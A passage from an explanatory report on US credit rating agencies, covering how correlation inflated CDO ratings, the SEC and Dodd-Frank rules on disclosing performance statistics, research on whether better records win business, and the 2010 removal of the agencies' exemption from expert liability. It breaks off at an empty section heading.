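An agency with no conflict of interest could still have overrated CDOs badly. The invented CDO described earlier owns 20 mezzanine tranches, each worth $15 million and from a different mortgage pool. Its AAA tranche is protected by $75 million of lower-ranking debt. Suppose each mezzanine tranche has a 5% chance of being wiped out and otherwise repays in full. The AAA tranche then loses money only if at least six mezzanine tranches are wiped out.

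If the mezzanine tranches fail independently of one another, the probability of six or more failures is

P = Σ C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20−k), summed from k = 6 to k = 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k tranches out of 20. The answer is 0.033%, or about one in 3,000.

Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a national housing slump. In a slump each mezzanine tranche has a 23% chance of failing, and without one it has a 3% chance. The overall chance is still 5%, because 0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3% = 5%. An agency that looked at each mezzanine tranche separately would see no difference from the first case. But in a slump there is about a 30% chance that six or more tranches fail, so the AAA tranche now has about a 3% chance of losing money overall.

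| How the mezzanine tranches fail | Correlation between any two | Chance that the AAA tranche loses money | Average loss on the AAA tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 0.03% | 0.002% |
| More often in a slump | 0.08 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| All at once or not at all | 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

By the historical loss rates that Levin quotes, the first tranche easily deserves its AAA. The second has an expected loss more than seven times the AAA limit, although it would qualify as BBB. The third wouldn't come close to investment grade. The 20 mezzanine tranches have the same average risk in all three cases, and a correlation of only 0.08 is enough to lose the AAA rating. Doubling each tranche's chance of failure to 10% while keeping the failures independent would increase the risk less, raising the AAA tranche's chance of a loss to 1.1%.

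Correlation is also hard to estimate from good years. An analyst who studied a period without a national slump would see mezzanine tranches fail rarely and at scattered times, and might reasonably conclude that they were nearly independent. But each tranche depends on thousands of loans, often from many states, so a factory closure in one city won't wipe it out. A national slump might, and it would threaten the other 19 at the same time. Ashcraft and colleagues cite Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), who show that estimated default risks for structured bonds are very sensitive to correlation assumptions.

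Errors in RMBS ratings made CDO ratings worse, because agencies set the cushions in a CDO directly from the ratings of the mortgage bonds inside it and treated an inflated BBB as sound. The CDO market was much smaller than the RMBS market. Moody's rated $736 billion of CDOs and $4.7 trillion of RMBS between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. But the commission found in its final report that CDOs had created a new source of demand for the lower-rated mortgage tranches. The CDO ratings therefore helped to finance more of the risky lending that later undermined them.

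### The case for the ratings

The agencies' main defence was that nobody had foreseen such a steep fall in house prices. S&P's president, Devan Sharma, wrote in 2009 that the firm had assumed some decline, based on data going back to the Great Depression, but nothing as large as what happened. Angelides replied that a fall was an obvious possibility because house prices had risen 89% between 2000 and 2006. He added that prices had dropped only about 4% from their peak when Moody's began its mass downgrades in July 2007.

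The 4% figure is weaker evidence against the ratings than it seems. Many subprime borrowers relied on refinancing before their payments increased, so they could have trouble paying as soon as house prices stopped rising. The first mass downgrades covered hundreds of securities out of many thousands, and they don't prove that a 4% fall would have been enough to cause losses on the AAA tranches.

The default model built by Ashcraft and colleagues is a fairer test of what the agencies could have known. It predicted a sharp rise in defaults for deals issued in 2006 and 2007, but far fewer defaults than followed. An agency using the data of the time could have seen that new deals were getting riskier, though probably not how badly they would turn out. This excuses part of the error in the 2006 and 2007 ratings, but it doesn't excuse keeping the cushions level while the loans deteriorated.

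Another defence is that the bonds eventually paid most of what they owed. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig studied RMBS issued without a government-backed guarantee, a market that totalled about $5.8 trillion between 1987 and 2013. According to *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, a summary of their study by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), securities originally rated AAA had lost an average of 2.3% by the end of 2013. Subprime AAA securities lost less than that on average, despite their heavy downgrades.

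Mass downgrades can occur even when losses are small. If the hypothetical $100 million mortgage pool loses 22%, the first $20 million of losses wipes out the junior and mezzanine tranches, and the last $2 million falls on the $80 million AAA tranche, whose holders lose 2.5% of their money. S&P grades the likelihood of default, so by its standard the tranche's AAA rating was plainly wrong, even though an investor who could wait would get back nearly everything.

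The 2.3% loss that Ospina and Uhlig found on AAA mortgage bonds refutes the idea that the bonds were mostly worthless. The ratings were still inaccurate, because that loss is more than 45 times the historical AAA rate that Levin quotes and more than double the BBB rate. Some excess was to be expected in a slump, since a historical average includes good years, but the agencies had presented AAA as the grade that would survive a slump. Eventual repayment also didn't help banks and funds that had to sell after a downgrade, when prices were far lower.

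The defence is also weaker for CDOs. Ospina and Uhlig's RMBS figures don't cover them, and pool losses too small to reach the AAA mortgage tranches can still wipe out a CDO's AAA tranche.

Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, defends the ratings by arguing that they still ranked securities in the right order. Mandel combined Moody's and S&P's figures for RMBS and CDOs rated in 2006 and followed the securities for ten years. The higher the original rating, the lower the share that defaulted. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, published the paper, which lists no funder.

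Ashcraft and colleagues also found useful information in the ratings. Mandel concludes that agencies can reasonably be expected to judge relative risk within a sector, since nobody can predict how deep a recession will be. That is a lower standard than the agencies set for themselves when they told investors that grades were comparable across sectors. Ranking securities correctly also does little to protect a bank whose capital requirement depends on the letter grade, because uniformly inflated grades preserve the ranking but leave the bank with too little capital.

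### Error and bias

These records show that the ratings were too high, by a wide margin for securities issued in 2006 and 2007. They give much less evidence about whether the agencies made honest errors or leaned towards the ratings their customers wanted.

Some of the error seems to have been unintentional. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that some firms believed their own models and kept the top tranches of CDOs, which they probably would not have done if everybody had known the ratings were false. The agencies also had little data on the newer kinds of mortgage, which lenders had only recently begun to offer in large numbers.

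Other errors persisted after an agency had the means to correct them. In July 2006 S&P introduced a stricter RMBS model that required 40% more protection for BBB subprime securities. In the invented pool, the cushion below the BBB tranche would have had to grow from $5 million to $7 million. S&P applied the new model to new deals but didn't retest the securities it had already rated. Moody's did the same when it strengthened its own model. Many investors therefore held bonds whose ratings the agencies' new models might not have supported.

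Even then, the default record can't show why the ratings missed. Suppose an analyst assumes that the 20 mezzanine tranches are independent when their true correlation is 0.08. The analyst may have had no data from a national slump, or may have known that a higher correlation would send the issuer to a competitor. Either way, the CDO receives the same AAA rating and suffers the same losses. Internal emails, legal settlements and ratings from periods when agencies had no new fees to win are more direct evidence of motive. Favouritism towards large issuers is harder to explain as an accident, but analysts who had worked with a bank on dozens of successful deals could have come to trust it too much without thinking about the fee.

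## The published performance statistics: what agencies must disclose and who uses them

A clear public record of an agency's failed ratings would be enough for an investor to stop trusting the agency, even without knowing why the ratings failed. Every NRSRO has to publish performance statistics, which show how often its ratings changed and how often the borrowers it rated defaulted. If issuers and investors compared these statistics and took their business to the agencies with the best records, an agency that sold inflated ratings would lose future income. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, the threat of that loss keeps agencies honest.

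Congress required rating agencies to disclose performance statistics in 2006, before the financial crisis. In 2010, Dodd-Frank added a requirement that people be able to compare these statistics across agencies.

### The rules of 2006 to 2009

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 required agencies to include performance statistics in their applications to become NRSROs. The provision, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, requires statistics over "short-term, mid-term, and long-term periods" but does not specify how to calculate them. Once registered, an agency must make the statistics public and update them within 90 days of the end of each year.

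The SEC set the disclosure requirements in stages. In June 2007 it introduced Form NRSRO, the registration form, and put the performance statistics in Exhibit 1. Rule 17g-1 covers how agencies file and update the form. At first agencies had to report only how often ratings had changed, and the SEC didn't fix the length of the periods. In February 2009 it set the periods at one, three and ten years and added default rates.

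The SEC also wanted the raw data published so that outsiders could calculate an agency's record. In February 2009 it amended its record-keeping rule for agencies, Rule 17g-2, to require each agency to publish the full histories of a random 10% of its outstanding issuer-paid ratings in every class of debt where it had about 500 or more such ratings. In November it added the histories of all ratings first given on or after 26 June 2007. Agencies could wait one year before publishing a change to an issuer-paid rating and two years for any other rating, since some of them sell access to their ratings.

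All this came too late to influence the mortgage ratings of 2004 to 2006. But according to GAO, several agencies were already publishing default and transition figures voluntarily, so a complete lack of statistics can't explain why those ratings were inflated. Better tables wouldn't have helped much with the new kinds of mortgage either, because even an accurate ten-year table published in 2006 would have followed bonds that existed in 1996, which were backed by very different loans.

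### Ten agencies, no common method

In September 2010 GAO reported on the 2009 performance statistics of all ten agencies then registered with the SEC. It concluded that readers couldn't use the statistics to compare agencies, which the rule was meant to let them do.

The basic table is a transition matrix. An agency takes all the ratings outstanding on a start date (a cohort) and shows what each grade's ratings had become by a later date. In GAO's invented example, 1,181 borrowers had an A rating on 1 January 2009. By the end of the year, 91.3% were still rated A, 1.3% had risen to AA and 6.9% had dropped to BBB. If the agency ranks borrowers well, its higher grades should change less and default less than its lower ones.

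The SEC hadn't said how to fill in such a table, and the agencies' transition rates differed in four ways:

- Some agencies reported only the latest cohort, while others averaged many cohorts. One averaged every year from 1981 to 2009.
- Most agencies started a new cohort each year, but one started a new cohort each month.
- Some agencies left withdrawn ratings out of their calculations, and others included them.
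- One agency left out moves to default altogether.

These choices could affect the published figures more than the quality of the ratings did. In 2009 S&P's B-rated companies defaulted at nearly four times their long-run average rate, so two agencies with identical records could have published very different figures if one used the latest year and the other a long average. Both methods are legitimate, because a long average is a better guide to the future and a single year's cohort shows how the ratings held up in a particular slump.

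Leaving defaults out of the transition tables is harder to defend. If a company rated AAA in January had gone bankrupt in June, the agency's table would not have shown it.

For corporate ratings alone, nine agencies used at least five different combinations of these methods, and GAO couldn't determine which methods one agency had used.

Exhibit 1 was also supposed to include default rates based on initial ratings, but only two agencies reported them that way. Most used the rating at the start of the period. Suppose an agency rated a mortgage bond AAA in 2006, cut it to CCC in 2008 and saw it default in 2009. A one-year table for 2009 counts this as the default of a CCC bond, which looks like a good forecast. A table based on initial ratings counts it as the default of a AAA bond, which is what matters to an investor who bought it in 2006.

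For a company with decades of history, though, the initial rating may be useless for judging the agency. If a firm deserved AAA thirty years ago and has since declined, the decline doesn't show that the agency made a mistake. GAO therefore thought initial ratings were more informative for structured finance than for companies.

Agencies also disagreed about how to treat time. In a hypothetical group of 100 borrowers with the same rating, 10 default in the first year and the agency withdraws its ratings on 40 others. In the second year, 5 of the remaining 50 default.

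| Treatment of withdrawn ratings | Calculation | Two-year default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in, as if they never defaulted | 15 ÷ 100 | 15% |
| Count them only while they still had a rating | 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) | 19% |
| Leave them out from the start | 15 ÷ 60 | 25% |

GAO found that agencies used versions of all three methods. Four agencies also published percentages without saying how many ratings they were based on, so a reader couldn't tell whether a 20% default rate meant one borrower out of five or 10,000 out of 50,000.

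### The missing borrowers

The bottom row of GAO's hypothetical table shows how much withdrawn ratings can matter. That row starts with 40 borrowers rated CC, just above the bottom of the scale.

| Outcome after one year | Borrowers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rated B | 8 | 20% |
| Rated CCC | 8 | 20% |
| Defaulted | 8 | 20% |
| Rating withdrawn | 16 | 40% |

The default rate is 20% (8 of 40) if the agency counts all the borrowers, and 33% (8 of 24) if it leaves out the 16 with withdrawn ratings.

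Both figures could be wrong, because the table doesn't show what happened to the 16 borrowers after the agency stopped rating them. The true default rate could be anywhere from 20%, if they all repaid their debts, to 60%, if they all defaulted. The 33% figure is right only if they defaulted as often as the borrowers that kept their ratings.

Agencies often withdraw a rating because the debt has matured. They also withdraw ratings when the borrower stops giving them enough information, which is a worrying sign in a company already rated CC. A high withdrawal rate could therefore mean that many borrowers repaid, or that many of the weakest ones stopped giving agencies enough information to rate them.

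Three of the four agencies GAO asked said they kept looking for defaults after withdrawing a borrower's rating and added any they found to their statistics. One agency said such cases made up about 20% of the defaults it reported for companies, financial institutions and insurers. If it had stopped looking, it would have reported about a fifth fewer defaults without any change in its ratings. A simple comparison of default rates could therefore penalise the more conscientious agency.

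### Why outsiders couldn't recalculate the figures

The published rating histories were supposed to get around these problems by letting researchers apply one method to every agency's data instead of relying on the agencies' tables. GAO tried this with the random samples from seven agencies and couldn't produce reliable statistics.

Some of the obstacles were clerical. No agency published a guide to its variables, so GAO had to ask several agencies what the columns meant. One sample mixed ratings of companies with ratings of individual bonds and gave no way to separate them. Three agencies' rating histories didn't always begin with the first rating. One agency didn't treat default as a rating, so its file contained no defaults.

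The choice of ratings was a deeper problem, because agencies drew the random samples from ratings that were still outstanding. This excluded every borrower whose rating they had already withdrawn. Three of the samples contained no defaults or similar failures.

The file of all ratings since June 2007 was larger, but it left out companies that an agency had first rated before that date. GAO looked in one agency's file for company-level ratings of Ford, General Electric and Allstate and found none. Another agency told GAO that newly rated companies tended to be speculative grade, so the file would make its ratings as a whole look much riskier than they were.

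*The Performance Disclosures of Credit Rating Agencies* (Bai 2010) describes similar problems. The sample from Moody's alone had 463,061 rows and 17 variables. A.M. Best, which specialises in insurers, listed the insurer Unum as a corporate issuer, while S&P listed it as an insurance company. Agencies also used different symbols for default. An analyst with enough time could reconcile the labels but could not recover the missing ratings.

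### What Dodd-Frank standardised

Section 932 of Dodd-Frank directed the SEC to require disclosures that were comparable between agencies. The disclosures had to be free, easy to find on each agency's website and clear to investors with different levels of experience. They also had to include ratings the agency had withdrawn.

In 2007, the SEC considered a standard method for calculating performance statistics. Some commenters objected that agencies defined default differently and that common measures could interfere with how they produced ratings. Such interference would also have been a legal problem, because the 2006 Act banned the SEC from regulating ratings and rating methods. Congress kept that ban in 2010 but ordered the SEC to make the agencies' statistics comparable. The SEC can therefore tell agencies how to count defaults but not how to assign ratings.

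The SEC proposed its new rules in May 2011 and adopted them in August 2014. The final version, the SEC's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014), runs to more than 200 pages in the Federal Register, and only a small part of it deals with performance. That part made four main changes:

- All agencies publish the same set of tables, covering one, three and ten years.
- They calculate the tables in the same way, by following the ratings outstanding at the start of each period to its end.
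- A common minimum definition of default applies to everyone. An agency may count more events as defaults, but not fewer.
- Rule 17g-7(b) requires rating histories in a format that computers can read.

The changes to Form NRSRO took effect in January 2015 and Rule 17g-7(b) in June 2015, nearly five years after Dodd-Frank.

The new tables have separate columns for debts that the borrower paid off and for ratings that the agency withdrew for other reasons. In GAO's CC example, a reader could now see whether most of the 16 missing borrowers had repaid or had lost their ratings for other reasons. The 20% default rate would be close to the truth if 14 had repaid, but the reader would have reason to distrust that rate if the agency had withdrawn all 16 ratings for lack of information.

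Even when agencies calculate their performance statistics the same way, their ratings aren't equivalent. GAO warned in 2010 that some agencies try to rate "through the business cycle", which means they don't react to every change in the economy, while others update their ratings more often. The first approach makes ratings look more stable in the published statistics, but so does waiting too long to downgrade a failing company, at least until the company defaults. Some agencies also rate different kinds of borrower, so their default rates may differ because of the borrowers rather than the analysis.

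Dodd-Frank also required the SEC to make agencies publish a form with each rating that discloses, among other things, "the expected probability of default" and the expected loss if default occurs. Probabilities can be tested more directly than letter grades. If an agency gave 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default and 60 defaulted, anybody could see that its forecast had been too low.

Producing the statistics doesn't seem to take agencies much time. When the SEC asked in June 2026 for comments on extending its paperwork requirements for Form NRSRO, it estimated that they take the industry about 2,300 hours a year, according to PRIA's *SEC Wants More Paperwork From Credit Raters* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks federal rules. That averages about 200 hours for each of the 11 registered agencies for the whole form, which includes more than the statistics in Exhibit 1.

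### Reading a table with one AAA rating

The small agency Egan-Jones is an example of what readers can and can't learn from the standard format. Exhibit 1 of its *2025 Form NRSRO Annual Certification* (2025) covers financial institutions, insurers and corporate issuers. The ten-year corporate table follows 1,138 long-term ratings from the end of 2014 to the end of 2024, one of which was AAA.

The AAA row covers only that company, so it shows 100% in one column whatever the outcome. Egan-Jones's ten-year AAA default rate would be 100% if the company defaulted and 0%, the best possible score, if it didn't. Neither rate would be much evidence of the agency's judgement.

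A clean record proves little here. In S&P's long-run figures, about 0.67% of AAA companies default within ten years, so an agency needs about 150 AAA ratings before it can expect to see even one default at that rate. If Egan-Jones's AAA companies were ten times as likely to default, each would still have a 93% chance of getting through the decade without defaulting.

Egan-Jones had 22 companies rated AA in the same table. If none of them had defaulted, that would fit S&P's AA default rate of 0.65%, but it could also happen with much weaker companies. If each of the 22 had the 10.44% ten-year default risk of an S&P-rated BB company, and they defaulted independently, there would still be a 9% chance of no defaults. BB is speculative grade, so even a record of no defaults wouldn't firmly rule out the very serious error of rating speculative-grade companies AA.

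Combining grades makes it easier to detect ratings that are too generous. The table contains 721 investment-grade companies. At S&P's default rates, and ignoring withdrawals, a group with the same mix of grades would have about 13 defaults in ten years. If 30 companies defaulted, an investor would have good reason to worry. But the investor couldn't tell from the combined figure whether the agency had been too generous with its A ratings, its BBB ratings or both, and a bank or fund manager usually needs to know about a particular grade.

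The tables for shorter periods include more ratings but leave less time for a rated company to get into trouble. The one-year corporate table starts with 4,157 ratings at the end of 2023, including 612 at BB- and only two at AAA. The one-year table for financial institutions again has a single AAA. Egan-Jones was rating nearly four times as many companies by then as in 2014, so its ten-year record also comes from a much smaller business than the one a customer would hire today.

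The large agencies have far more ratings, so they can produce better statistics. This works against one of the rule's aims, which was to help small agencies prove themselves. A new agency with excellent judgement would need years to build a record that shows it, and would have to win customers in the meantime.

Agencies also have some room for judgement in deciding what counts as a default. Egan-Jones normally treats a missed payment as a default even during a grace period (the extra time a borrower has to pay), unless it believes the borrower will pay before that period ends.

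### Does a better record win more business?

The statistics can discipline agencies only if somebody acts on them. Bai tested whether issuers gave more work to agencies with better records, using long-term ratings of industrial companies, financial institutions and insurers from 2000 to 2009. The ratings came from seven agencies that charge issuers: Moody's, S&P, Fitch, the Canadian agency DBRS, A.M. Best, and two Japanese agencies, Japan Credit Rating Agency (JCR) and Rating and Investment Information (R&I).

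The SEC's rules didn't exist for most of that decade, but Bloomberg had been selling rating histories since the 1990s, and nearly every large financial institution subscribed. Bai reasons that issuers could have seen the agencies' records through the banks that advised them. If issuers ignored the information then, they might also ignore it in Exhibit 1.

Bai used four measures of performance, each over the previous year and the previous three years: defaults, falls from investment grade to speculative grade or default (known as "fallen angels"), all rating changes, and changes of three notches or more. A higher number counts as a worse record on all four. The market leaders' results for industrial companies look bad.

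| Agency | Share of new issuer-paid industrial ratings, 2000–2009 | Average one-year default ratio | Average one-year fallen-angel ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | 42.7% | 5% | 7% |
| Moody's | 31.1% | 6% | 7% |
| Fitch | 16.9% | 1% | 7% |
| JCR | 3.5% | 1% | 6% |
| R&I | 3.0% | 0% | 3% |
| DBRS | 2.8% | 2% | 3% |

Among industrial companies, the correlation between an agency's one-year default ratio and its new business the following year was 0.51, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Agencies with higher default ratios therefore tended to get more new business. The correlation was similar for financial institutions, at 0.47, but there was no significant relationship for insurers.

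A simple correlation could just mean that the largest agencies happened to have more defaults. Bai therefore ran a regression, which estimates how much each factor matters while holding the others constant. The regression used 154 observations, each giving one agency's share of one sector in one year, to estimate how that share depended on the eight performance figures and the agency's share in the previous three years.

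The full equation explained about three quarters of the variation in market share, and previous share accounted for nearly all of that. Its coefficient was 0.85, so an agency whose past share was 10 percentage points higher was predicted to have a current share about 8.5 points higher. Seven of the eight performance figures had no statistically significant effect. The eighth, large rating changes in the previous year, was weakly significant but opposite to the expected direction, with less stable ratings associated with a larger share.

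Issuers might prefer an agency from their own country, so Bai repeated the test on ratings of foreign issuers only. The coefficient on previous share rose to 0.90, and a higher one-year default ratio was now associated with a significantly larger share of new business. More fallen angels were associated with a smaller share, as the theory of reputation predicts, but the evidence was weak. When Bai looked only at 2007 to 2009, when the agencies' failures were widely known, no measure of performance had a significant effect.

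### How much the test can prove

The regression is good evidence that business moved slowly between agencies, but much weaker evidence that the market leaders produced worse ratings.

Bai's default ratio divides an agency's defaults by its total number of ratings, regardless of grade. An agency that rates many risky companies will have more defaults even if it grades every one of them correctly. If 90% of the companies one agency rates are BBB and 10% are B, S&P's average default rates imply that 0.4% of them would default in a year. If another agency's companies are half BBB and half B, 1.5% would default. The second agency would look almost four times as bad even though its ratings were equally accurate.

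This makes the Japanese agencies especially hard to compare. Their published samples contained only Japanese companies, so their low default figures may reflect those companies and how Japanese banks treat them as much as good analysis. Bai recognises that these agencies couldn't compete with Moody's globally and puts more weight on DBRS, which worked in Canada, the United States and Europe. But DBRS had under 3% of new industrial ratings. That leaves few agencies to support a general conclusion.

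The regression also treats previous market share as separate from performance. If S&P had earned its position through decades of good ratings before 2000, part of the 0.85 would reflect that record. The test can detect only whether one to three years of recent results affect how much business an agency gets, and a sensible issuer might not want to switch agencies because of one bad year.

Bai's market shares are also problematic, since they come from the random samples that agencies published under the 2009 rule. GAO found those samples unrepresentative because they left out withdrawn ratings. Many ratings from the early 2000s would have ended before 2009, so the market shares for those years depend on the ratings that survived. Bai also had no fee data and had to assume that the agencies' prices were competitive.

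Even with these weaknesses, the persistence of market share is hard to dismiss, because it appears in every version of the test and Bai found no significant shift in shares between the three years before the 2006 Act and the three years after it. In industrial ratings, the main change was between the two leaders, as S&P's share fell from 47.0% to 39.9% and Moody's rose from 21.5% to 37.5%. Fitch, DBRS and JCR all lost share.

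Bai blames the format of the data. People faced with a lot of complicated information tend to rely on a simple signal, which here is a famous name. A company's finance director can easily defend hiring Moody's, but would have to explain hiring an unknown agency with a better three-year default record. Investors also expect the usual names. GAO adds that private contracts and investment guidelines often name particular agencies, so some funds might be unable to buy the bonds of an issuer that chose a different one.

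Another explanation is that a large number of fallen angels might attract issuers shopping for a generous rating, even though investors might see it as a warning. Bai's results can't distinguish this from brand loyalty. If this explanation is correct, clearer statistics wouldn't help much under the issuer-pays model unless investors used them to insist that issuers hire a better agency.

Insurance is a partial exception. A.M. Best, an insurance specialist, issued about 40% of new ratings in that category. It changed its ratings far less often than the other agencies did, and its default and fallen-angel ratios weren't significantly different from theirs. A specialist can therefore compete with the large agencies, but the data don't show whether customers chose A.M. Best for its stable ratings or because it was already established in insurance.

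### Making the records easier to use

Bai recommends ranking the agencies publicly, as the research firm Morningstar does for mutual funds with its star ratings. Diane Del Guercio and Paula Tkac found that investors moved money into funds that gained a star and out of funds that lost one, even after allowing for the funds' underlying performance. In an older experiment, Edward Russo gave supermarket shoppers a list of products sorted by unit price instead of a separate label on each shelf. The shoppers spent about 2% less, although the prices were the same.

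These examples make it plausible that a simple ranking would have more influence than a large data file. But shoppers and fund investors benefited directly from choosing well, and an issuer doesn't benefit in the same way from a more accurate rating. Bai's other suggestion addresses this more directly by requiring issuers, when they register new debt, to explain their choice of agency in light of its record. Senator Al Franken had proposed going further and having a board assign rating work according to performance, but Congress left this out of the final Dodd-Frank Act.

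In April 2009 the European Parliament approved rules requiring the Committee of European Securities Regulators to collect standardised data on agencies' ratings and performance and publish it in a central database. The database was still being tested in July 2010. In the United States, each agency instead posts its figures on its own website. A central database saves readers the work of finding and matching the files, but a small agency would still have few AAA ratings to report, and issuers would still have no reason to look at the data.

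The disclosures may have helped people who never chose a rating agency. Kim, Park and Wilson (2026) find that the disclosures required by the 2006 Act made markets more informative to company managers. Managers can learn from market prices what investors think of their companies' prospects, so better information about ratings could help them even if no agency lost a customer. But the Act also made agencies disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, so the benefit may not have come from the default tables.

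A 2023 review found that academics had made almost no use of the performance data, though they would seem to be natural users of it. The availability of commercial data may be one reason. Bai took the number of new ratings from the agencies' public samples, but took the defaults and rating changes from purchased Bloomberg records.

The SEC could also use the records. Under the U.S. Code, it can suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a particular class of securities if the agency lacks the money or management to produce ratings with integrity. When deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether the agency's ratings for that class have been inaccurate "over a sustained period of time". The SEC can therefore act on a bad record even if issuers are happy with it. But defaults are so rare among a small agency's highest-rated securities that a sustained failure could take decades to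 detect.

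## Legal liability for bad ratings: what Congress changed and how the agencies responded

Bai's figures suggest that an agency with a poor record could keep its customers. Even then, an investor who lost money on a AAA bond can sue the agency for damages. American law gave the agencies strong defences against such suits until 2010, when Dodd-Frank removed several of them. The agencies' response to one of these changes stopped a large bond market for a day.

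### Opinions and experts

For decades the agencies told courts that a rating is an opinion about the future, and that the First Amendment protects it much as it protects a newspaper editorial. Some courts agreed, including a federal appeals court that ruled for Moody's against a school district in 1999 and a Texas court in the Enron litigation in 2005 (Partnoy, *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, 2017).

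The argument has some force. About one in 35 companies that S&P rates BBB defaults within ten years, so a default doesn't prove that a BBB rating was careless, let alone dishonest. An agency that had to pay for every default would in effect be insuring investors. But an agency that calls a bond safe while privately doubting it misleads investors, and arguably so does one that calls it safe without checking.

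The other main protection came from the SEC. A company that sells securities to the public files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors read. If the filing contains misstatements, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue the company and any expert, such as an auditor or engineer, who agreed in writing to be named in it. To avoid this expert liability, the expert has to prove that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds for what it said. The investor doesn't have to prove that the expert was careless.

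From 1982, the SEC's Rule 436(g) let issuers quote NRSROs' ratings in their filings without making the NRSROs liable as experts under Section 11. Other rating agencies had no such exemption, though Partnoy found no case in which a court held one of them liable under that section.

In October 2009 the SEC asked for comments on dropping the rule. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB* (2011), a letter of protest to the SEC, describes the 11 comments the SEC published. Five came from employees and consultants of S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS, all opposing the change. Moody's chief operating officer predicted that agencies would rate fewer borrowers and that smaller borrowers would find it harder to get credit. Two lawyers writing for Moody's warned of "crushing liability". Four commenters, including the California public employees' pension fund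 (CalPERS) and associations representing mutual funds and other large investors, wanted the exemption removed. Congress settled the question before the SEC acted.

### What the 2010 Act says

Section 939G of Dodd-Frank provided that Rule 436(g) "shall have no force or effect", which exposed NRSROs to expert liability from 22 July 2010.

Section 933 deals with lawsuits and penalties more generally. It replaced a 2006 clause under which registering with the SEC did not take away any of an agency's legal defences. Under the new text, the law's enforcement and penalty provisions apply to an agency's statements as they do to those of auditors and securities analysts. The agency's statements also no longer count as "forward-looking statements". Since 1995 a safe harbour has protected many corporate forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker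 knew they were false. A rating is a forecast, so without this exclusion an agency might have escaped liability by including such warnings.

Congress also addressed the opinion defence in Section 931, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations*. It found that rating agencies do "fundamentally commercial" work, and that the law should hold them liable on the same terms as auditors. But a finding by Congress can't decide how far the Constitution protects speech, and Partnoy thinks the defence may still succeed in a case with favourable facts.

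The rest of Section 933 concerns what an investor must show at the start of a fraud case. Since 1995 a complaint has had to state specific facts that support a "strong inference" of dishonesty or recklessness. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. While the judge considers a motion to dismiss, the investor generally can't demand the defendant's documents.

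Guo's *Credit Rating Agency Reform* gives an example of how hard it was to sue a rating agency successfully. Lloyds Bank sued Moody's over its ratings of notes from National Century Financial Enterprises, which later collapsed. In 2008 a federal court in Ohio rejected Moody's free-speech argument but still found the complaint too weak. The court suggested that Lloyds should have identified the documents that had alerted Moody's to the problems, which Lloyds could hardly have done before it was allowed to see Moody's files.

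Under Section 933(b), the facts no longer have to suggest that the agency knew its rating was wrong. It is enough if they strongly suggest that the agency "knowingly or recklessly failed" to do either of two things:

- investigate the security reasonably
- obtain reasonable verification from sources independent of the issuer and the underwriter, the bank that sells the securities

An agency that sincerely believed the incomes borrowers stated on low-documentation mortgages in 2005 had a good defense against a fraud claim. But under Section 933(b), an investor could argue that the agency was reckless not to check a sample of those incomes.

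This is of limited help to investors, who still need specific facts and a strong inference, and must still find those facts without the agency's documents. Guo adds that federal courts in New York already accepted evidence that a defendant had failed to check information it had a duty to monitor. The new standard could therefore be stricter there than the old one.

Section 932 gives the SEC the power, described earlier, to suspend an agency for one class of securities. A long run of inaccurate ratings alone isn't sufficient grounds, so an agency with ample money and staff might keep its registration despite a terrible record.

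Section 932 also requires each rating to carry an attestation that no other business activity influenced it. This requirement is less noticed but could matter more in court. A forecast is hard to prove false, but the attestation is a claim about what happened inside the agency, which a single email could disprove.

### The standoff of July 2010

The repeal of Rule 436(g) let rating agencies block some public sales of asset-backed securities, which are bonds paid from pools of loans such as car loans, credit card debts or mortgages. Under another SEC rule, Regulation AB, if a sale depended on the bonds' getting a particular rating, the issuer had to disclose this in the prospectus and name the agency. After the repeal, the issuer also needed the agency's consent to be named as an expert, and the agency could refuse.

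Ordinary corporate bonds were at less risk because companies could leave the ratings out of their filings. The law did not require these bonds to have ratings, as Banking Day's *Public bonds no longer rated by agencies* explained at the time.

The dispute developed quickly.

- 15–20 July: Moody's, S&P and DBRS announce in turn that they will not consent. Fitch takes the same position.
- 21 July: President Obama signs Dodd-Frank. Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, reportedly pulls a $1.08 billion sale of bonds backed by car loans.
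- 22 July: The repeal takes effect and public sales of asset-backed securities stop. Late in the day the SEC's staff send Ford Motor Credit a "no-action" letter. For six months they will not recommend enforcement against any issuer of asset-backed securities that leaves the ratings out of its prospectus. Ford's sale goes ahead.
- 27 July: Staff guidance allows issuers to put ratings in separate marketing documents, outside the registration statement.
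- 23 November: A second letter extends the waiver "pending further notice".

The agencies kept rating these bonds, and investors could still see their ratings, but the agencies refused to accept expert liability for the ratings.

The November letter, the SEC's *Regulation AB Item 1120* (2010), gives the staff's reasons for the waiver. The agencies were still unwilling to consent, so without the waiver nobody could make a registered offering of asset-backed securities. Registration also gives investors other protections, and the SEC needed time to finish the rules that Dodd-Frank required.

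The letter still appears to be in force in 2026, more than fifteen years later. The SEC's online copy carries no notice of withdrawal. The disclosure rule that the letter suspends in practice was still in the regulations in May 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 229.1120 (Item 1120) Ratings*. When the SEC reopened parts of Regulation AB for comment that September, the overview of its *Concept Release* (2025) mentioned loan-level data on mortgages and the definition of an asset-backed security, but not the ratings requirement. The SEC adopted its main Dodd-Frank rules for rating agencies in 2014, so the need for more time now does little to explain why the letter remains in force.

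### Did the SEC give way too soon?

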